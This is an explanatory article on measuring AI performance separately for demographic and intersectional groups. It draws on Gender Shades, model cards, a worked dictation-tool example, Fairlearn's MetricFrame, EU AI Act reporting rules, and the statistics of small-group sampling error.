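# Disaggregated and Intersectional Evaluation: Measuring How Well AI Systems Work for Different Groups

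## What disaggregated evaluation is and why averages are not enough

A disaggregated evaluation reports an AI system's performance separately for each group of people. Evaluations more commonly report a single figure for everyone in the test, such as 94% accuracy. A disaggregated evaluation can use the same test cases and count mistakes the same way, but it first sorts the cases by the people they concern, such as women and men or speakers with different accents. Other fields adopted this practice earlier. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which requires clinical trial results by race, gender and age.

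A disaggregated evaluation tests for quality-of-service harm, which occurs when a system works worse for some groups of people than for others. A dictation program that garbles the speech of people with a Scottish accent does this kind of harm even if nobody intended it and the program never produces an insulting word. AI systems can also harm people in other ways, such as stereotyping or demeaning them, but a table of error rates will not show this.

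People in a single-factor group, such as women, share one characteristic, while people in an intersectional group, such as women over 80, share two or more. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposes a standard document to accompany a released model, calls single-factor groups "unitary". The gap is the difference in a performance metric between two groups, or between the best-served and worst-served groups when there are more than two.

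Accuracy is only one possible metric. The standard one for speech recognition is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. Suppose a caller says "please move my appointment from Tuesday morning to Thursday afternoon" and the software writes "please move appointment from Tuesday morning to the thirsty afternoon". It dropped "my", added "the" and turned "Thursday" into "thirsty". Three errors in ten spoken words is a word error rate of 30%.

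A common metric for detection systems is the false negative rate, the share of true cases that the system misses. For example, a test of software that screens eye photographs for disease might include 50 women and 50 men who have the disease. If the software misses 5 of the women and 10 of the men, the false negative rates are 10% for women and 20% for men, a gap of 10 percentage points. The number of healthy patients in the test does not affect these rates.

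### How an average hides a failing group

Barocas and colleagues give a simple example. A test set has 100 data points, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. The system gets every case in group A right and every case in group B wrong. Its overall accuracy is 90%, even though the accuracy gap between the groups is 100 percentage points, the largest possible.

Overall accuracy is the average of each group's accuracy, weighted by that group's share of the test set. Here, that gives 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%. Failing every case in a group therefore lowers overall accuracy by no more than that group's share. If group B had made up only 1% of the test set, overall accuracy would have been 99%, even though the system still failed every case in that group.

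An overall score weights each group by its share of the test set, rather than its share of the people who will use the system. If the test set includes few members of some group, how well the system works for them will barely affect the overall score, even if they make up half of its eventual users.

### How single-factor results can hide one too

The obvious remedy is to report results for women and men, and then for younger and older people. This helps, but it can fail in the same way as the overall average did, because a single-factor result is itself an average over everyone in the group. Take four groups of equal size with these error rates:

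| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| 60 and over | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| All ages | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The error rate is the same for women and men, and for younger and older people, so every single-factor gap is zero. But younger women and older men experience fifteen times as many errors as the other two groups, and the intersectional gap is 28 percentage points.

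The example would also work with numbers other than 28. Let *a* and *b* be the error rates for younger women and younger men, and *c* and *d* the rates for older women and older men. Equal results by gender require *a* + *c* = *b* + *d*, and equal results by age require *a* + *b* = *c* + *d*. Together, these conditions mean that *a* = *d* and *b* = *c*, but they don't limit the difference between *a* and *b*. A system that failed every younger woman and every older man, but made no errors for anyone else, would pass both comparisons.

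Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) gave the general problem its name in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their example concerns decisions rather than errors: a classifier accepts Black men and white women and rejects everyone else, so each race and each gender is accepted exactly half the time. Such exact cancellation is a toy case, but they also found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real datasets.

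Checking every combination is not a complete answer either. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of characteristics, so ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching a rich collection of such groups for a fairness violation is computationally hard in the worst case, though they also showed that ordinary learning algorithms can often do the search in practice. Evaluators also need to limit what counts as a group. If they can define groups after seeing the results, any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong.

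### Where the idea comes from

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described the same blind spot in American courts decades before anyone measured it in software. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), she recounts how five Black women sued General Motors, arguing that its seniority system carried forward the effects of past discrimination against Black women. According to evidence at trial, the company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in seniority-based layoffs during a recession.

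In 1976, the Black women who brought *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* lost in federal district court. The court would let them claim race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both". It found no past sex discrimination for the seniority system to perpetuate, because General Motors had employed women well before 1964, but those women were white. The court dismissed the race claim and recommended that the plaintiffs join another suit against the company, which they resisted because theirs was not purely a race claim. Crenshaw concluded that this approach protected Black women only so far as their experience matched that of white women or of Black men. She notes that other courts had held that the law did protect Black women as such.

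A second case in the article shows that a group can be too small for separate figures to reveal discrimination. In *Moore v. Hughes Helicopters*, the court refused to let a Black woman represent all women at the company, so she had to prove her case with statistics on Black women alone. There were so few of them that, in Crenshaw's reading, she could not have shown discrimination even if it had occurred.

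Crenshaw argued that adding Black women to an existing framework would not be enough, because the framework had developed around other people's experience. Disaggregated evaluation takes up only the narrower part of her argument that can be shown in a table, such as separate results for Black women.

### Gender Shades

The study that brought intersectional evaluation to wide attention in AI was Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. In April and May 2017 they tested three commercial gender classifiers, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Each takes a photograph of a face and returns "male" or "female". (The binary labels are the companies' own, and the researchers criticised them as reductive.)

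The researchers first considered two established face datasets as sources of photographs: IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, and Adience, which has 2,284 people. They labelled the faces by skin type and found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of IJB-A, about 22 people, and 7.4% of Adience. A classifier could therefore misclassify every darker-skinned woman and still score above 90% on either dataset.

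So they built their own, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. It holds official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries' parliaments were close to gender parity, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a standard classification of skin, and the researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each covers a wide range of appearance. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the finished dataset, and no combination of gender and skin group exceeded 30.3%.

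These were the error rates:

| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 0.7% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
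| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Unlike in the toy example, the single-factor results here did reveal a problem, but they understated it and partly misidentified whom it affected. Microsoft's 10.7% error rate for women is an average of 20.8% for darker-skinned women and 1.7% for lighter-skinned women. The Face++ results by skin type alone, 16.5% for darker skin against 4.7% for lighter skin, hide the fact that nearly all of the difference came from women. The classifier did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men.

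Differences in image quality are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison within South Africa, whose parliament had consistent portraits and both lighter- and darker-skinned members. They found the same pattern there, with Microsoft's classifier making no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassifying 23.8% of darker-skinned women. This doesn't establish that skin colour itself was the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might go along with facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that were scarce in the training data.

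These figures describe products from 2017. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing*. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Overall error also fell, by 5.72 to 8.3 points, so the companies had not achieved the improvement by serving other people worse. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that were not in the first study. Amazon's classifier got 31.37% of darker-skinned women wrong, and that of Kairos, a smaller firm, got 22.50% wrong. These rates were close to those of the original three companies before their updates. Publicly naming the first three companies probably explains part of the difference, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there is no way to tell how fast they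 were improving on their own.

### Gaps in a recent speech model

*You Have a Face for Radio* (Nachesa, Niculae and Gautam, May 2026), a speech recognition study with an unusually clean design, suggests that such gaps have not gone away as models improved. Some newer recognisers use video as well as sound, because lip movements help when a recording is noisy. The study tested whether the face in the video changes how well such a model transcribes the voice.

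The researchers took 150 English recordings, 50 each from speakers with Indian, US and UK accents. They also took 500 photographs of faces, 50 for each combination of two genders and five ethnicities (Asian, Black, Indian, Latino and white, as the photograph collections label them). Software then animated every face to speak every recording, which produced 75,000 videos. Because every group of faces speaks the same audio, a gap between groups cannot come from accent, vocabulary or microphone. The researchers ran the videos through two models, Google's general-purpose Gemini-2.5-Flash and the specialised lip-reading recogniser mWhisper-Flamingo, once with clean sound and once with a babble of background voices.

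The largest gap appeared in mWhisper-Flamingo on clean, Indian-accented speech. Its word error rate was 4.05 percentage points higher with an Indian man's face than with an Asian man's. On the same recordings, the largest gap by ethnicity alone was 2.06 points and the gap by gender alone was 1.14 points, and neither was statistically significant. Gemini had similar but smaller gaps. On Indian-accented speech with background noise, its word error rate averaged about 39% and was 2.73 points higher with Asian men's faces than with white men's.

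Some of this pattern is inevitable. A single-factor result is an average of intersectional ones, so the largest intersectional gap can never be smaller than the largest single-factor gap, and with ten groups to compare, some sizeable differences will arise by chance. To account for this, Nachesa and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and measured how often the biggest difference in the shuffled data matched the one they had observed. Across the twelve combinations of model, accent and noise, eight intersectional gaps passed this test. In five of those eight cases, an evaluator who reported gender and ethnicity only separately would have found no significant gap.

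The effects are small compared with the differences between accents. mWhisper-Flamingo averaged 24.13% on clean Indian-accented speech and 13.47% on US-accented speech, though recording quality may explain part of that difference. The videos are also synthetic, and Google has since released newer Gemini models. But overall averages also hide differences between accents in natural recordings. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) describes 129 hours of role-played customer calls by speakers with fourteen English accents. On these calls, recent openly available recognisers showed a large gap between the best-served and worst-served accents, even when their average was strong.

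## Designing an evaluation by group and publishing it in a model card

Suppose a company sells clinics a dictation tool that types doctors' and nurses' spoken notes into patient records. Staff with some accents complain that they spend longer correcting its mistakes, and the company wants to know whether the tool works worse for them. The company could sort last month's errors by accent in an afternoon, but whether the table meant anything would depend on choices that Barocas and colleagues set out as a series of questions for evaluators.

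### The goal

Evaluators use an exploratory evaluation to look for possible gaps and a confirmatory one to test a hypothesis they fixed in advance, for example that the tool's word error rate is higher for nurses who learned English as adults than for native speakers. Because a confirmatory evaluation has to rule out other explanations, it is feasible mainly for a few groups and in settings where little else affects performance. Barocas and colleagues regard most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory. These are still useful because they show where a confirmatory test is worth running. It would be a mistake, though, for a company to search forty groups, find one bad result and report it as if it had predicted it.

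The company also has to decide which people it wants to evaluate the tool for. A clinic that wants to know whether the tool failed its own nurses last year can use recordings of those nurses. Predicting how well the tool will work for future customers' staff is harder, because the company needs speakers who resemble those staff without yet knowing who they will be.

Outside evaluators are more credible, but they usually can't see inside the tool and may have less money. If the company tests before release, it can find gaps before they harm anyone. It can test the tool on recordings in a laboratory, or observe it in a working clinic to learn whether staff catch the errors. It can also test the whole tool or one component. For instance, if every speaker reads the same script, a gap probably comes from how the software handles sound rather than vocabulary. Publishing the recordings would let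 others check the results, but it would also expose the speakers and make misuse easier.

### The groups and the conditions

Accent is the obvious characteristic to start with because of the complaints. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for both single-factor and intersectional groups. They note that many evaluators concentrate on groups that are already disadvantaged, because poor service can compound an existing injustice. Four accents, two genders and two age bands make sixteen intersectional groups, and a confirmatory test needs enough recordings from each.

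Additional factors, meaning anything besides group membership that affects performance, can produce gaps between groups. Suppose the tool gets 10% of words wrong in quiet offices and 20% on noisy wards, whatever the speaker's accent. If staff with Nigerian accents make 80% of their recordings on wards and staff with Scottish accents make 20% of theirs there, their error rates will be 18% and 12%. The table will show a gap of six percentage points even though accent has no effect on the tool's accuracy.

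The company can test on recordings that reflect the noise in real use. The 18% and 12% figures then correctly describe what each group experiences but don't show why the groups differ, so Barocas and colleagues consider this approach suitable only for exploratory work. The company can instead hold noise constant by testing everyone in a quiet office, which makes the gap disappear. In this example, that would correctly show that accent is not the cause, but the gap would also disappear if noise reduced accuracy more for one accent than for another. Barocas and colleagues give a real example from face detection, where poor lighting reduces accuracy more for people with darker skin, so a test in good light hides the problem.

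The third way is to vary the noise by recording every group both in offices and on wards. This gives the most conclusive results but is expensive. With two noise levels and three microphones, the sixteen groups become 96 combinations. The evaluator also has to think of the relevant factors beforehand, and may well miss some.

### The source of the recordings

Reusing an existing dataset is the cheapest option. The collection of role-played customer calls would supply fourteen accents, but not the drug names or the ward noise. The company could instead scrape medical lectures from the web, choosing a variety of speakers. But lecturers don't talk like people dictating notes, few of them will have agreed to take part, and the company would have to guess which groups they belong to.

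Clinics that already use the tool could provide recordings with the relevant vocabulary and background noise. Few of these recordings would have group labels, and any of them might contain confidential details about patients. They could also make the tool look better than it is, because nurses it regularly misunderstood may have stopped using it and left no recordings.

Finally, the company could pay clinicians to record new notes. This costs the most, but it lets the company recruit enough people from each group, ask them how they describe themselves, control the noise and obtain consent. Barocas and colleagues judge it the best basis for a confirmatory evaluation, but they warn that recruitment can put an extra burden on groups that are already disadvantaged. They also cite a project in which many people with disabilities were unable to record and upload the samples that might have improved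 systems for people like them.

### The metric and the size of a gap

Word error rate weights all words equally, so dropping "the" counts as much as dropping "no" from "no chest pain". The company might add a false negative rate for drug allergies, the share of spoken allergies that the tool fails to record. It should also count false positives, which are allergies the tool records though nobody mentioned them. Different errors can harm different people, since a missed allergy endangers the patient and many small errors waste the nurse's time.

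Evaluators can then describe the same gap in two ways. Barocas and colleagues imagine a system with a false negative rate of 0.01 for women and 0.10 for non-binary people. The absolute gap is 0.09, or nine percentage points. In relative terms, the system misses ten times as many cases for non-binary people. Neither figure is enough without the other, as some further pairs of rates show:

| Misses in group 1 | Misses in group 2 | Absolute gap | Ratio of misses | Ratio of successes |
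|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 9 points | 10 | 1.10 |
| 41% | 50% | 9 points | 1.2 | 1.18 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.09 points | 10 | 1.001 |

The absolute gap measures the extra harm per use. In the first row, 1,000 spoken allergies lead to 10 omissions in one group and 100 in the other. The third row has the same tenfold ratio but only 0.9 extra omissions per 1,000. The ratio shows a disproportion that is easy to miss when the numbers are small, but it depends heavily on whether the evaluator counts failures or successes. Success rates of 99% and 90% both sound good. Barocas and colleagues quote the US standards agency NIST on this "high-nineties" effect, in which readers stop noticing differences between numbers close to 100. Because the misses cause the harm, it is probably clearest to report both groups' miss rates alongside the absolute gap and the ratio.

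### Who belongs to which group

To evaluate by group, the company needs to know which group each speaker belongs to. It can ask the speakers, have listeners judge, or use software to infer the group. A speaker's own account is the best guide to identity, and it matters most when official documents are wrong, as they can be for transgender people. A listener's judgement instead records how a speaker comes across, which may be what an evaluator of accents wants. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using either self-identified labels or labels that the dataset clearly marks as perceived. Where neither is possible, they suggest using public figures whose identities are known.

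Wrong group labels can make a gap in error rates look smaller than it is. If two groups of equal size have true error rates of 10% and 30%, and software puts a random fifth of each into the other group, the measured rates become 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% and 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 30% = 26%. The table would then show a gap of 12 points instead of 20, with no sign that the labels were wrong.

Evaluators can avoid assigning people to social categories such as gender or race by grouping them by observable traits, such as vocal pitch. But traits have fuzzy boundaries too (Barocas and colleagues ask how short hair must be to count as "short"), and results by pitch will not establish whether the tool serves women worse than men. An evaluator who uses pitch as a proxy for gender is again assigning people to a gender, and also implies that all women sound alike.

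The case for collecting labels is that a company can't find a gap without them, and the gap harms people whether or not anyone has measured it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, calls detecting and correcting bias a substantial public interest and lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnicity or health, for that purpose. The permission previously covered only providers of "high-risk" systems. It now also covers organisations that deploy such systems, and providers and deployers of other AI, though only exceptionally, where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards.

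One objection to recording people's ethnicity or disability is that the data can leak or be used for a purpose they didn't agree to. Labelling people without asking them can also be demeaning. Some people may not want their group evaluated at all, however useful the results, which raises the question of who is entitled to decide for them. For the dictation tool, these objections seem strong against labelling every user but much weaker against using a separate panel of paid volunteers who describe themselves. A panel would still miss people who distrust the company, and they may include those the tool serves worst.

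A general-purpose chatbot often has no information about who is using it, but its evaluators can sort conversations by content. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes in which visitors to the website LMArena compared answers from 53 language models. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software, and the models' rankings changed from one type of prompt to another. A person who wants help with a medical question therefore learns less from the overall ranking than a programmer does. But these results can't show whether older people get worse medical answers than younger ones, because the prompts were grouped by type rather than by who wrote them.

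### The model card

Having made these choices, an evaluator has to tell readers about them, or the numbers will be hard to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues designed the model card for this purpose. It is one or two pages long and has nine sections, which the dictation company might fill in like this:

| Section | Possible contents for the dictation tool |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version, date, type of model, contact address |
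| Intended use | Dictated notes that a clinician checks; not live conversations |
| Factors | Accent, gender, age, speech impairments, noise, microphone |
| Metrics | Word error rate and missed allergies, and why the company chose them |
| Evaluation data | Who made the test recordings, and under what conditions |
| Training data | The same for the training recordings, or at least their mix of speakers |
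| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and each combination of groups |
| Ethical considerations | Risks to patients, use of sensitive data |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the test, further tests needed |

The "factors" section lists relevant factors, which could foreseeably affect performance, and evaluation factors, for which the card gives results. Developers should explain any difference between the two lists. If the company suspected that speech impairments mattered but had no recordings from people who have them, it would include speech impairments only in the first list. A clinic that employs a doctor with a stammer would then know that the good average was not evidence of how well the system works for that doctor.

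For the quantitative analyses, Mitchell and colleagues ask for single-factor and intersectional results, with confidence intervals where possible to show the uncertainty in each figure. They also suggest a second test set of harder cases that goes beyond the users the developer expects.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives the example of a smile detector trained and tested on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The detector was intended for uses such as finding smiling photographs or describing images to blind people, and its model card rules out using it to read emotions. The relevant factors were gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity, but the evaluation covered only gender and age because no public smiling dataset had labels for the rest. The gender and age labels recorded how annotators perceived each face, as male or female and as young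 or old.

The card's four error rates all lay between 0.04 and 0.14 across the whole test set, but they varied more between groups. Men as a whole had a higher false negative rate, so the detector missed their smiles more often. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, meaning that more of those labelled as smiling were not. Reporting results only for men and for older people separately would have obscured the problem with older men. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might not suit a diverse audience, and suggested training it further with pictures of older men.

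A group can also have a higher false discovery rate because fewer of its members are smiling in the photographs, even if the detector works equally well on their faces. Suppose that a detector misses 10% of smiles and wrongly reports a smile on 10% of unsmiling faces, in every group. If 50 of 100 people in a group are smiling, it reports 45 smiles correctly and 5 wrongly, a false discovery rate of 10%. If only 20 of 100 are smiling, it reports 18 correctly and 8 wrongly, a rate of 31%. This effect is a good reason to publish several error rates together, as the card does.

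A second example card covers software that scores how toxic a comment is. Its evaluators did not need to label users because they put terms such as "lesbian" and "gay" into template sentences and compared the scores. The first version of the software did badly on several of these terms and a later version gave more equitable results, so a card can soon mislead if nobody updates it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's reliability depends on the people who fill it in.

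### What developers do in practice

In *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems*, Madaio, Egede and colleagues (2022) tried out the design process of Barocas and colleagues with teams that build AI products. They worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. They interviewed a manager from each team, then held two workshops in which the team planned a disaggregated evaluation. Seven teams completed both phases.

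The teams had trouble with almost every choice. A few had a standard metric, but most had to argue about what good performance meant. On a fraud detection project, the auditors wanted a strict model and the money-transfer companies wanted a lenient one. The team let its paying customers choose the metric, and the people whose payments the system might wrongly block had no say. To identify groups at risk, practitioners wanted to consult people with direct experience, but they had no process for doing so and relied on their colleagues' backgrounds instead. Their employers' privacy rules kept them from demographic data, so some considered asking fellow employees for theirs. One practitioner pointed out that this would cover only "people who type like us, talk like us".

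When deciding which groups to prioritize, practitioners considered how severe the harm might be, the risk of bad publicity, the importance of each market and how easily they could fix a problem. Three of the seven teams mentioned the last of these, and one practitioner gave British English as an example of a quick fix, though language software serves other groups worse. Madaio and colleagues recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so their participants were probably more interested in the subject than most developers, and other teams may well do less.

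Developers' publications since then suggest that group results are still uncommon. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined the reports that developers published with 186 models. They scored the coverage of each topic as 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with limited explanation and 3 for a detailed account. For "performance disparity", or unequal performance across groups, the quarterly averages weighted by number of models come to 0.74 for 2024 and 0.68 for the first three quarters of 2025. The average release therefore scored below the level of a vague mention. OpenAI averaged 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67, while Hugging Face and the Chinese developer Z.ai scored zero. BigScience and Cohere had the highest scores in the published comparison, at 2.33 and 2.0. Both are known for multilingual models, so their scores may partly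 reflect results by language rather than by gender or age.

Independent evaluations scored much higher, averaging 2.64 across all topics against 0.77 for developers. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Reuel and colleagues found the independent studies by searching for these topics, but marked developers down for leaving a topic out. The scores also measure how much a publication discloses, not whether the evaluation was sound. Still, Reuel and colleagues' interviews suggest that developers lack incentives as well as methods. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

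Model cards have become popular. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but a metric can be a single overall figure rather than a result for each group. Newer proposals are meant to make such documents more informative. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that collects scattered results for 5,816 models into a common record and flags what is missing. *Position* (2026) proposes "Fairness Cards" for generative models, whose results can vary with the wording of a prompt or from one run to the next. These cards would disclose the prompts, how much the results varied and how often the model refused to answer. Both developers and outside researchers can fill them in, and one of the two sample cards comes from an academic audit of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

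### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act will require some reporting by group, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring. In the European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 13* requires such a system's instructions to include, "when appropriate", its performance for the specific people or groups on whom it is intended to be used. *Annex 4* of the same text requires the technical documentation that providers must prepare for regulators to include degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups, without the words "when appropriate". Regulators may therefore see group results that customers and the public do not. Neither provision lists the groups, sets a metric or mentions intersectional results.

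These duties do not apply yet. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in products already regulated by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices, will follow on 2 August 2028. The 2026 amendment postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

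The dictation tool may fall outside the high-risk rules. The amendment specifies that software which only assists users or makes a service more efficient has no "safety function", one of the features that can make a system high-risk. A tool that also suggested diagnoses could be covered as a medical device, but for plain transcription a clinic would probably still have to ask the company for results by accent.

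## Computing results by group and the sampling error of small groups

Once test cases have group labels, calculating results by group takes a few lines of code. Knowing how far to trust those results is harder, because each group is smaller than the whole test set and chance affects its results more.

### MetricFrame

Fairlearn, an open-source Python package for assessing and improving the fairness of machine learning models, computes results by group with a tool called MetricFrame. The ten cases below come from its reference page. To make them easier to follow, suppose they are patients whom software screens for a disease, with 1 for disease and 0 for none. The patients' ages are also not in the original.

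| Patient | True value | Prediction | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Female | 60 and over |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Female | Under 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Female | Under 60 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Female | Under 60 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | Female | 60 and over |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Male | Under 60 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | Male | Under 60 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | Male | 60 and over |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | Male | Under 60 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | Male | 60 and over |

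MetricFrame needs one or more metric functions, such as accuracy, and three inputs from the table: the true values, the predictions and the "sensitive features", which are the characteristics that define the groups. If sex is the only sensitive feature, MetricFrame splits the ten rows into five for women and five for men, then applies each function to all ten rows and to each group separately.

| Output | Meaning | Accuracy here |
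|---|---|---|
| `overall` | Result for everyone | 70% |
| `by_group` | Result for each group | Women 80%, men 60% |
| `group_min` | Lowest group result | 60% |
| `group_max` | Highest group result | 80% |
| `difference` | Highest minus lowest | 20 points |
| `ratio` | Lowest divided by highest | 0.75 |

The worst-served group has the lowest result when the metric is accuracy and the highest when it is an error rate. The metric can be any function that compares true values with predictions, so the dictation company could write one that computes the word error rate from two sets of transcripts.

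If the evaluator supplies both sex and age as sensitive features, MetricFrame forms the intersectional groups:

| Group | Accuracy | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 60 | 100% | 3 |
| Women 60 and over | 50% | 2 |
| Men under 60 | 100% | 3 |
| Men 60 and over | 0% | 2 |

The difference is now 100 points, but it depends on two older men. For this reason, Fairlearn's *Intersecting Groups* strongly suggests adding a count to the metrics whenever groups intersect. If a combination has no members, its result appears as "NaN" ("not a number").

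The evaluator can instead supply age as a control feature. The four group results stay the same, but MetricFrame now compares women with men only within each age band. The difference is zero for patients under 60 and 50 points for older patients, and the overall result splits into 100% and 25%. Control features are useful for conditions that the evaluator expects to affect performance. In the dictation example, where the six-point gap between accents came entirely from noisy wards, an evaluator who used noise as a control feature would find no gap on the wards or in the offices.

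Fairlearn's developers advise particular caution with these features. They give the example of a lender that compares approval rates within income bands. Past discrimination may have put more people from some groups in the lower bands, and a comparison within bands doesn't account for that.

Each added feature also makes the groups smaller. The worked example in Fairlearn's *Metrics with Multiple Features* uses US census data on 14,653 people and treats them as loan applicants. Splitting them by race and sex gives six groups, the smallest with 254 people. Adding three credit bands and two loan sizes gives 36 combinations, of which one is empty and two contain one person each. Both single-person groups get a perfect score on a metric that combines precision and recall, because the code returns 1 when a group has no positive cases and no positive predictions. A reader who didn't see the counts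 might think these were the best-served groups in the table.

### How fast groups shrink

Groups can be very small in medical data too. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) imagine a hospital that uses a model to identify diabetes patients at high risk of readmission within 30 days, so that it can offer them extra care. Dividing their test set of 5,000 patients by gender, age band and race or ethnicity gives 32 groups. Eight of these have fewer than 10 people, and nearly half have fewer than 25.

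Herlihy and colleagues use the term "standard estimate" for a group's performance computed only from that group's own data, which is what MetricFrame reports. The standard error measures how much such an estimate typically varies from one random sample to another. For an error rate *p* in a group of *n* people, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the true error rate were 20% for everyone, the standard errors would be:

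| Group | Patients | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5,000 | 0.6 points |
| Women | 2,689 | 0.8 points |
| Women over 80 | 620 | 1.6 points |
| Hispanic women over 80 | 6 | 16 points |

Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of group size, halving it takes four times as many people. The estimates for all women and for women over 80 would usually fall within about three points of the true rates. With six people, the measured rate can only be 0%, 17%, 33% and so on, so it can't equal the true rate of 20%. The model would make no errors on them 26% of the time (0.8⁶), and about 10% of the time it would get at least half of them wrong. An evaluator could easily report perfect service or a serious failure for this group even though its true error rate was the same as everyone else's.

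False negative rates are even less certain. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan point out in *KAISEN* (2026) that the precision of these rates depends on the number of true cases in the smaller group. If one in ten of the 620 women over 80 were readmitted, their false negative rate would be based on 62 people and have a standard error of about 5 points. At the same readmission rate, the six Hispanic women would more likely than not include no readmitted patients, and their false negative rate would then be undefined.

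### Bootstrap intervals

A confidence interval is a range built so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value at a stated rate, usually 95%. Fairlearn's MetricFrame can calculate one for each of its results. The developers added this feature in *v0.10.0* in December 2023, according to the release notes, and it is still in the current documentation.

MetricFrame uses bootstrapping, which treats the test set as a stand-in for the population. It draws a row at random, puts it back and draws again, until it has a new dataset as large as the original. Some rows appear in the new dataset several times and others not at all. The evaluator chooses how many of these datasets to make (`n_boot`) and which quantiles of the results to report (`ci_quantiles`), such as 0.025 and 0.975 for a 95% interval. Setting `random_state` makes the draws repeatable.

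The example in Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* has 18 people. The model selects five of the seven people in one group, or 71%. In 100 resampled datasets, the middle 68% of results for this group ran from 50% to 89%. The developers suggest that about 100 resamples can give reasonable estimates. That seems low for a 95% interval, because each end would depend on the two or three most extreme resamples. Running a few thousand would usually take little computing time.

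Drawing more bootstrap resamples doesn't make up for having too few people in a group. If the model makes no errors on a group of six, every resample of that group also has no errors, so the bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0%. This interval suggests complete certainty, even though six people provide very little evidence about the group's error rate. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also describes bootstrap intervals as unreliable for extremely small samples.

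Fairlearn's developers warn that it is also a mistake to conclude that two groups are equally well served because their intervals overlap. The intervals may overlap only because both are wide, and they can overlap slightly even when a direct test would find a statistically significant difference.

### Gaps that come from chance alone

Suppose a system has a true error rate of exactly 20% in each of 32 groups, so there is no real gap between them, and the evaluator tests 25 people from each. On average, the group with the fewest errors will have 1.3 and the group with the most will have 9.4, a gap of about 32 percentage points. This gap appears because subtracting the lowest result from the highest compares the two groups that chance affected most.

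*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that the common summaries of differences between groups all exaggerate those differences. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups, every summary exaggerated more as the number of groups grew. A company that compared 15 age groups and 40 languages could therefore conclude that its product had a worse problem with language than with age, even if the true differences were the same.

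Lum and colleagues proposed measuring the variance between groups instead, because its inflation has a simple formula:

expected variance of the measured results = true variance + average squared standard error

In the example of 32 groups, each standard error is 0.08, so the measured results have an expected variance of 0.08² = 0.0064 even though the true variance is zero. Subtracting the average squared standard error corrects for this. When the difference is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

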